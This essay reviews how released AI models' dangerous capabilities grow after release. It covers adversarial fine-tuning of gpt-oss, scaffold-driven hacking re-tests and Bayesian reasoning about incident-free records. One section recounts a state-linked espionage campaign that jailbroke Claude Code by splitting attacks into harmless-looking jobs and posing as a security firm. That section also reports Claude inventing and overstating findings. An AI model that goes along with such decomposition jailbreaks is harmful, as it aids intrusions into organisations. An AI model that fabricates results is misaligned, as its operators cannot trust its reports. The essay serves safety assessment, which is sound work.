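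*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) turns the same idea into a test. It trains a random fraction of a model's weights for 100 steps and divides the resulting score by the score from training all the weights. It repeats this on models of similar size thought to lack the behaviour. If the suspect model reaches half its full score with a tiny fraction of its weights and the comparison models reach only a tenth of theirs, the suspect model probably had the behaviour already. The test depends on having good comparison models, and for a new frontier model there may be no similar model known to lack the behaviour.

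For a safety assessor, the amount of training needed to bring out an ability matters more than the label. Almost anyone with the weights can unlock an ability that takes one example, while an ability that takes thousands of expert answers is a problem mainly if a capable group decides to collect them.

### Does reinforcement learning reveal or create reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, and Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If this training mainly makes existing reasoning more reliable, the older weights already contained much of the ability, and the safety records of models released before it understated what those models could do. Those records may have been accurate if the training creates new ability.

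*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities a model already has. It studied training on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as maths and programming, and found that before this training, the models could already produce the lines of reasoning they used after it. Six popular training methods gave similar results. As training went on, models solved typical problems more often, but the range of problems they could solve at all often narrowed. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

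*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A curriculum is an ordering of training problems, usually from easy to hard. It could plausibly make a difference because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a success that never occurs, as the maths results of Greenblatt and colleagues show. A model that first learns from easier problems may begin to succeed at harder ones that it would never have solved by chance.

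The two views are closer than they seem. If a raw model gets each step of a three-step problem right 1% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve it about half the time. The successful reasoning was among the raw model's possible outputs, so in one sense training only revealed it. But nobody could have used the raw model to solve the problem, so for practical purposes the ability is new. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, so one correct answer in a million does not count as an ability.

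Higher benchmark scores can't distinguish the two cases, because a model's score on a single attempt rises in both. It is better to compare the trained model with many attempts by the raw one. But a model may still get a short numerical answer right without sound reasoning, so the 2025 study also examined the reasoning itself.

I think the training methods of early 2025 more likely revealed abilities the model already had than created new ones, but the result does not rule out that longer or better-ordered training creates new ability. For safety, the success rate of the model before further training matters most. If it solves a task in 2% of attempts and a program can recognise success, anyone willing to pay for repeated attempts could already use the ability. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, hardly anyone could have used the ability until somebody trained the model further.

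### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They used a nearly finished version of the model, a version that almost never refused, and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

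For biology, the researchers trained the model on relevant questions and on finding information with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used simulated networks in which a model must carry out a sequence of steps.

They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download.

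| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
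| Four tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The model's biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser, though the extra training also improved some biological skills. On the written questions, its score rose from zero to above the experts' level of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at debugging protocols.

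Further training raised the model's score on professional hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, which probably left less capability to draw out. Training on successful examples and choosing among several possible actions at each step also added no more than four points.

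Wallace and colleagues estimated that repeated attempts would help more, with the model solving 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be feasible on a private copy of a program, but hardly on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

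The test is much stronger evidence than a score for the released version alone, because it assumed an attacker with better training methods than most real attackers have. It still does not establish an upper limit, because Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small sets of training data. They acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds or a further round of training on biological texts might have improved the model more. But they did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so gpt-oss probably added even less to what attackers could already obtain than the scores suggest.

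Basing release decisions on comparisons with existing models can also let danger build up, because each new model may look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Their review covered models popular in October 2025, so it does not show what the developers of later models have done.

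The result for gpt-oss can't replace tests of those later models. Amazon (2026) released Ergo in December with open weights that users can customise with their own data. On Amazon's own software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than o3. Those tasks do not measure biological or hacking skills. However, Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to its weaknesses as an agent, and newer models are much better agents. An attacker who fine-tuned one of them would therefore start with a much more capable model.

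## Computer security: from better scores to real attacks

In computer security, researchers have repeatedly re-tested released models with better agents and got much higher scores. Hacking suits this kind of work because an agent can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

### Google's re-test of Meta's benchmark

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small programs with deliberate memory errors for a model to exploit. No model did well, and Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. But in this test, the model was given a whole program and had to produce one input that would trigger the error, without running the program or writing out any reasoning.

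Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated two parts of the benchmark with an agent called Naptime. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python and an automatic check of its answers. One part tested buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. With Naptime it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 when only the best of ten attempts counted. Extra attempts explain little of the rise, because the model reached only 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt.

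On the other part, advanced memory corruption, the often-quoted rise from 0.24 to 0.76 exaggerates the agent's effect. The 0.24 was another model's score, as GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Some of the programs also had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it and allowed 20 attempts in both cases, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with a plain prompt and 0.55 with Naptime.

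Weaker models gained less. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score went from 0.19 to 0.21 in 20 attempts. One reason was that the prompt never mentioned a flaw to exploit. Adding a sentence that said there was one raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, from 0.26 to 0.72.

Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into Big Sleep and tried it on real software. In autumn 2024, Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had introduced that February. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

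Researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code as a starting point and asked it to look for related errors. A fuzzer, a conventional tool that runs a program on many altered inputs, failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. But the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for that specific program would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

### Simple agents on a school-level contest

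InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a contest for high school students. GPT-4 solved 40% of them in the original 2023 paper. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and that September a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA reached 72%. By December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had reached 95% (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

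These four scores come from different models and slightly different sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone on the same 85 tasks. With an agent modelled on the benchmark's own, GPT-4o solved 30% in one try and 50% in ten. With Palisade's agent, it solved 92% in five tries. The headline 95% required a second model, o1-preview, to do the planning.

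None of Palisade's changes was new. The agent could read everything it had done, had common hacking tools and more turns, and wrote down a thought before each action. It also made a plan partway through. Reversing any one of these changes lowered the agent's score by no more than ten points, so the gain came from many small improvements to a poor set-up.

Turtayev and colleagues worried that some answers were in the GPT models' training data, because their agent occasionally guessed the answer to a different task. When they told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine tasks right, seven of them within two turns. Memorised answers may have raised the scores somewhat, but they would have helped the weaker agent too, so they probably don't account for most of the difference between 50% and 92%.

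### What a small budget buys

Five weeks of work by specialists is a modest effort, and much of it can be automated. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip) or the equivalent, which cost under $36. The attacker had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and no help from people or stronger models.

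The researchers tried five ways of using the budget:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps per attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to the 58% baseline. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also helped on tasks the model had not trained on.

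Developers' pre-release tests covered little of this. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts per task, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. Neither company let the model revise its prompt or scaffold, or train on its successes. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outsiders have used scaffolds to bring out more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

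The table compares the three re-tests in which a fixed model and a starting score are known.

| Re-test | Model and release date | Weaker set-up | Better set-up | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand, June 2024 (buffer overflows) | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.20 in 20 attempts | 1.00 in 20 attempts | A framework in development since mid-2023 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, version of August 2024 | 50% in ten attempts | 92% in five attempts | About five weeks |
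| Wei and colleagues, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | 58% in one attempt | Above 81% in several attempts | Eight GPU-hours, under $36 |

All three are gains after release in the strict sense, since the models were already public. The comparison in the last row makes the better set-up look stronger than it is, because it had several attempts and the other had only one. But an attacker who can try again at no risk does have that advantage.

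### Many teams, one contest

A single testing team may overlook an approach that others would find. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) therefore offered $7,500 in prizes for the best AI agents in a public hacking contest in March 2025. They set the difficulty so that Palisade's own agent would solve about half of the 20 tasks, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th among 403 teams, nearly all of them human.

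More development time did not necessarily bring a better result. One team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another 17 hours, yet both agents solved 19 tasks, as did Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest. Palisade's older agent solved 14. Petrov and Volkov do not list the models behind all the agents, so the contest can't serve as a dated before-and-after comparison. Still, the results far exceeded the expectations of the organisers, who were experienced at elicitation.

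Agents did less well in a second contest a week later. About two-thirds of its 62 tasks required the agent to interact with another machine. The best agent solved 20 tasks, which placed it in the top 10% of more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's version of Claude Code had solved 19 of 20 tasks in the first contest but solved only 5 in the second, because its scaffold was not designed to connect to other machines. A tester who had seen only the second result might have attributed the low score to the model instead of the scaffold.

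### From contests to defended networks

Contest scores overstate what an agent could do to a real organisation. Glazunov and Brand point out that a contest always contains a flaw. The agent also knows roughly where to find it, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system.

Defenders also react. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. Repeated attempts and rewritten prompts, the least resource-intensive methods in the study by Wei and colleagues, therefore work mainly on targets that an attacker can copy or reset. Against a live system, an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand and may get only one chance. The gains in the study were smaller under that condition.

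A better contest score is therefore good evidence that an agent can find flaws in software it can copy, but weaker evidence that it can break into a guarded network.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

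The attackers had built their own framework around Claude Code. It divided each operation into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and combined the results. It also kept track of progress, so an operation could continue over several days. Scaffolds perform the same functions in tests. The attackers got past Claude's refusals partly because each job looked harmless on its own and partly because the operators claimed to work for security firms.

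Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human attention.

That percentage measures labour saved, not new skill. The framework relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools that human hackers already use, and the custom software mostly connected Claude to them. A skilled team could have carried out the same intrusions without AI, though more slowly or against fewer targets.

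Claude also made mistakes that a human team would have been less likely to make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic does not name the version of Claude involved, so nobody outside the company can compare the campaign with the model's earlier test results. The company writes that it had expected such abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they developed at scale. In the operations it had described that summer, people were still directing the intrusions.

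The campaign is the clearest public case of a purpose-built scaffold turning a released model into a tool for real attacks. How much of the harm was due to a later gain in capability is unknown, because there is no record of what the group would have achieved with the same model without the framework. The jailbreak and the group's resources also played a part. The account comes from one company describing the misuse of its own product, and other cases are even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues note that it is rarely possible to tell confidently from incident reports whether AI or some other factor caused a change in attacks.

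### Older models and the Mythos flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic published some of the flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Other researchers soon gave the same code to publicly available models. If an older model could have found these flaws, its safety record had understated its ability.

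Two of these re-tests come from companies that sell AI security services and so have an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests by AISLE, mostly of small open-weight models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The third, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* by David and Gervais (2026), is academic work from University College London. The results depended heavily on how much code the model had to search.

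| Re-test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with background information | Found by all 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models, nearly by another |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, in small sections | Both models, 3 of 3 runs | Claude Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | The right file or files, whole | GPT-5.5, 3 of 3; a Claude model, 1 of 3; Kimi K2, 0 of 3 | None of the three models, in 9 runs |

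Kimi K2 recognised the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE showed it the faulty function, but missed it in all three runs when it had to search nearly 3,000 lines. Even its success with the single function is doubtful, because it still reported a flaw in all three runs when AISLE gave it a corrected version. A model that calls any suspicious code faulty will be right whenever the code it is shown is faulty. Of the six models tested on both versions, only gpt-oss-120b was right about both every time.

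The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the related objection that AISLE told the models where to look and hinted at the kind of error to expect. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

Vidoc Security gave less help. It chose the file, but the model being tested divided it into sections for separate agents to examine. In the FreeBSD case, the agent that covered the faulty function had 58 lines to focus on. An attacker could automate this procedure for a whole project. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning 1,000 files would cost less than $30,000, not counting the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms. Both models had only partial success on two other flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

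David and Gervais gave each model three attempts at each of six flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, the Claude model in one and Kimi K2 in none. When the models failed, it was usually because they settled too early on other suspicious code in the same file. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so it is unclear which one the researchers tested.

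The budget was also small, with at most 20 turns and 15 minutes per stage. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $3.40 each on average. David and Gervais stopped each stage once the model had read 250,000 tokens, whereas AISI's hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. They present the study as a comparison under fixed conditions and do not rule out that the models could find the flaws with more effort.

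### When the pipeline does the work

A further experiment, on a single known flaw, suggests that a good pipeline (a scaffold that passes code through several stages of search and checking) can do more with open-weight models. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that works out what a program is supposed to do and looks for violations. It reports that the agent, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw first credited to Mythos.

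*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) also reports a result on previously unknown flaws. It describes AgentFlow, a program that searches automatically for better scaffolds. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten and rated two as critical. The search used 192 GPUs for a week, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, 4,000 times as many as in the study by Wei and colleagues. Well-funded attackers could afford this, but few others could.

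Riegler and colleagues also show how a pipeline can make a weak model look capable. They built one around a model with only 1.2 billion weights and tested it on a small program with nine deliberate flaws. The full pipeline found all nine, but almost entirely because of conventional security tools. Without the hand-written search patterns and test inputs, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two.

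By Harding and Sharadin's definition, that model lacked the ability, and a record of its failures at such tasks would have been accurate. The danger came from the pipeline, which might have worked almost as well without a language model. Re-testing an older model therefore provides little evidence about its hidden ability unless the researchers also report what the pipeline finds without the model.

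### What the new model added

Better scaffolds for older models cannot explain all of the capability gains in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites independent tests in which no other model released during the paper's study period came close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting browser flaws.

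The public re-tests do not contradict this, because they mainly tested whether models could find flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos turned the FreeBSD flaw into a complete working attack. Vidoc Security did not attempt one. AISLE asked its models how they would overcome the main difficulty, and several suggested plausible approaches, but nobody tested them and none matched the one Mythos used.

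The size of the advance in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws made public across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so some of the increase may come from people searching more. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

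The same uncertainty was central to a dispute in June 2026. Riegler and colleagues recount that the US government suspended foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then switched them off for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June after testing the safeguards. Finding out what the jailbreak had added would have required testing older public models on the same code with equally good scaffolds.

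## What a clean record shows when capability keeps rising

Researchers could re-test older models on the Mythos flaws because Anthropic had published some of the answers. Assessors usually have no such answers and must rely partly on the absence of incidents so far. How reassuring that is depends on how likely an incident would have been if the model had the dangerous ability.

### A worked example

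Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a released model's weights can do a certain dangerous task. If the ability exists, the chance that someone elicits it within a year is q. If someone does, the chance that this leads to an incident people notice is r = 0.8. Suppose the year passes and no one notices an incident.

A model that lacks the ability was certain to have a clean year. A model that has it would have caused a visible incident with probability qr, so its chance of a clean year was 1 − qr. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

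P(ability, given a clean year) = 0.3(1 − qr) / [0.3(1 − qr) + 0.7].

If many skilled people tried hard, q might be 0.9. Then qr is 0.72 and the chance of a clean year is 0.28. The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084, the bottom is 0.084 + 0.7 = 0.784, and the result is about 0.11. If hardly anyone tried, q might be 0.1. Then qr is 0.08, the chance of a clean year is 0.92, and the result is 0.276 / 0.976, or about 0.28. After the same clean year, the assessor's suspicion falls by almost two-thirds in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

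| Chance that someone elicits the ability (q) | Chance of a visible incident if so (r) | Chance of a clean year if the ability exists | Probability of the ability after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.28 |

If people keep using the model weakly, a longer clean record adds reassurance only slowly. With q at 0.1 each year, the assessor would need just over 15 clean years to be as reassured as by one clean year with q at 0.9. Even that is probably too few, because the calculation treats each year as an independent chance, while the same weak methods are likely to keep failing in the same way.

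Risk can also rise sharply after a clean year. With q at 0.1, the chance of a visible incident in the first year is 0.3 × 0.08, or 2.4%. A clean first year is weak evidence that the ability does not exist, so it lowers the 0.3 only to about 0.28, and it provides no evidence about how good the next scaffold will be. If someone then publishes a better scaffold that raises q to 0.9, the chance of an incident in the second year is about 0.28 × 0.72, or 20%.

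Philosophers of science measure the strength of such evidence with the Law of Likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In the example, a clean year favours "no ability" by a factor of 3.6 when q is 0.9 and by 1.09 when q is 0.1. The same reasoning applies to fossils. If two species have a common ancestor, an intermediate form once lived, but few animals leave fossils that anyone finds. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore only slight evidence against common ancestry.

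In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that this probabilistic view does not fit how geologists and palaeontologists work. They argue from missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. For an AI model, the related hypotheses would be that no skilled person has tried the task, or that nobody would have noticed a success. An assessor can investigate both and use the answers to improve the values for q and r.

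### No incidents in a million uses

The Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability, which people may disagree about. Medicine has a well-known shortcut that doesn't need one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons that a series of operations without a death does not mean the risk is zero. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

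If each use of a product causes an incident with probability p, independently of the others, then n uses in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record over n uses would occur less than 5% of the time.

A million runs of an AI model without an incident give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the incident rate. At that rate, the next million runs would bring three incidents on average. This may be acceptable for minor fraud but not for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

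The bound also holds only if future uses resemble past ones. Suppose that next year most people will run the model for hours in a strong scaffold, but only 1% of the past million runs were like that. The bound for next year then rests on those 10,000 runs, so it is 3 in 10,000, which is 100 times weaker than the bound from all million clean runs.

The number of runs can mislead even when nothing changes. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If one company has a model read 900,000 nearly identical invoices, those runs provide little more evidence about other tasks than a handful of runs would. Undetected failures also weaken the evidence. If people notice only one incident in ten, a million runs without a reported incident support an upper bound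 on the incident rate of about 30 in a million instead of 3.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) points out that treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a firm's old model causes 2 incidents per 10,000 uses, and its new model has had 10,000 uses without an incident. The new model's upper bound is 3 per 10,000, so a firm that compares this with the old model's known rate will keep the old model, although the new one is probably safer. The paper recommends including everything already known in the starting probability and using the full range of uncertainty that results. This favours the Bayesian approach for decisions about AI models, where test results and similar models provide some prior knowledge.

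### When the conditions of use change

Reliability engineers studied clean records under changing conditions long before language models existed. They call the mix of requests and conditions that a system meets in use its operational profile. Two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates because one often enters something that triggers a fault and the other rarely does. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters while people keep using the program in the same way, but it might appear every day if they start using it differently.

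Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could yet use tests of a program in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. Engineers did not know how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, later solved part of the problem for systems such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They divide the situations a system may face into classes and count the clean tests in each. When the mix changes, they find the class whose share has grown by the largest factor. The bound weakens by roughly that factor:

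S = new share of the class / old share of the class.

In one example, a system has passed 3,000 tests in five classes, which puts an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 per 1,000 demands. Only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the third class. If that class rises to 10.2% of real use, the formula makes the bound 51 times weaker, and an exact calculation makes it 40 times weaker. The other 2,994 tests are almost no help, because the system could be failing often in the third class, which testers had barely examined. With another 300 tests of that class, the bound would have weakened by only a little over a factor of two.

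No past run used a scaffold invented after the model's release, so under their method every use of it might cause an incident. If the scaffold accounts for 5% of next year's runs, the upper bound on the overall incident rate cannot be below 5%, however many clean runs people made without it. A rate that high is implausible, but the reasons for expecting a lower one have to come from elsewhere, such as tests with similar scaffolds or knowledge of what the new one does.

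Industry sometimes accepts years of trouble-free operation as an argument for safety, called a "proven in use" argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) lists conditions for this. Outside influences must trigger the software's errors at random, and the triggering process must not change over time. Malicious users break the first condition because they search for a request that works and then repeat it, instead of choosing requests at random. Later capability gains break the second. Zhao therefore holds that reliability claims cannot replace separate arguments about safety and security.

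An old record can keep some value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which a self-driving car moves to a new setting. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the car's safety. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, that confidence rises to 84.4% if there is no evidence from the old setting, and to about 89.9% if there are also 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. Further evidence from the old setting adds very little.

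However, the car was moving to an easier setting, where adverse scenarios made up 9% of driving, compared with 14% in the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for vehicles whose design has changed, which also assume that the change was an improvement. A better scaffold makes a model more useful to its users but also more dangerous in the hands of an attacker. The assumption that lets engineers carry old evidence forward therefore fails when the risk is misuse.

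### Extending trust in steps

Even under constant conditions, past safety supports only limited claims about the future. Suppose an observer knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one way of representing this ignorance, the chance of a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After two years without failure, the chance of two more is one half and the chance of four more is one third. To have even odds of a billion further hours without failure, a figure in the range that aviation rules require, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

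In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back and found this basic message still valid. They explained that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They also said they would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

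One way around the problem is to seek confidence over only a short period at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Nobody can show in advance that every flight over that lifetime will be safe, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

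Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this idea into a calculation. If an assessor is already 92% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, each clean period supports 95% confidence in about five times as much further safe operation. The multiple depends heavily on the initial confidence. In the worked example, the assessor was 70% confident that the model lacked the dangerous ability, which would support 95% confidence in slightly less than half as much further safe use as the model has already had.

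The calculation measures use rather than calendar time, and the difference is large when a product is spreading. If a fleet grows at a steady rate, the multiple of five shrinks to 1.45 in calendar time. An AI model's use can grow much faster. If people use it ten times as much as last year, five years of use at last year's rate takes six months.

Bishop and colleagues state that the way people operate the system must not change. A developer can come close to meeting this condition by extending access in steps and keeping the tools and token budgets fixed within each step. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can run it in any way from the first day. Some safety engineers reject the stepwise approach even for self-driving cars, because the early steps expose other road users to a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable.

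### Hazards that give warning

A clean record is more reassuring when a hazard grows gradually. For example, a model that writes slightly better scam messages will cheat slightly more people, and banks will notice the losses long before any model can run a large fraud by itself. If a year passes without even small losses, a very large loss soon after is unlikely.

Other hazards appear only once a threshold is crossed. Someone who gets nine of the ten steps in making a biological weapon right still has no weapon, so there may be no small incidents before the first serious one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic harm from an autonomous AI would depend on it having several properties at once, including access to outside systems and the ability to keep operating. When only one condition is missing, meeting it can suddenly make a harm possible.

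The load on a bridge or an aircraft wing is an identifiable stress, so engineers can design the structure to carry far more than it ever will. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks such a stress factor. It fails because of specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee, and its success under slightly different conditions may not predict whether it will work.

A simple calculation shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden hazard. Suppose an attack has ten steps and stops at the first failure.

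| Success rate at each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 11% |
| 95% | 7.6 | 60% |

If only completed attacks cause visible harm, the incident record will show almost nothing in the first row and a serious problem in the third. The average number of steps completed rises much more steadily, so an assessor who can see failed attempts has a warning that the incident record does not provide.

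Safety researchers call accidents lagging indicators and the signs that come before them leading indicators. Bishop and colleagues give near misses and handovers to a human driver as leading indicators for self-driving cars. The closest equivalents for AI models are partial successes in tests and failed attempts in a developer's logs. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what others do with the model, so the developer has to depend on tests for threshold hazards.

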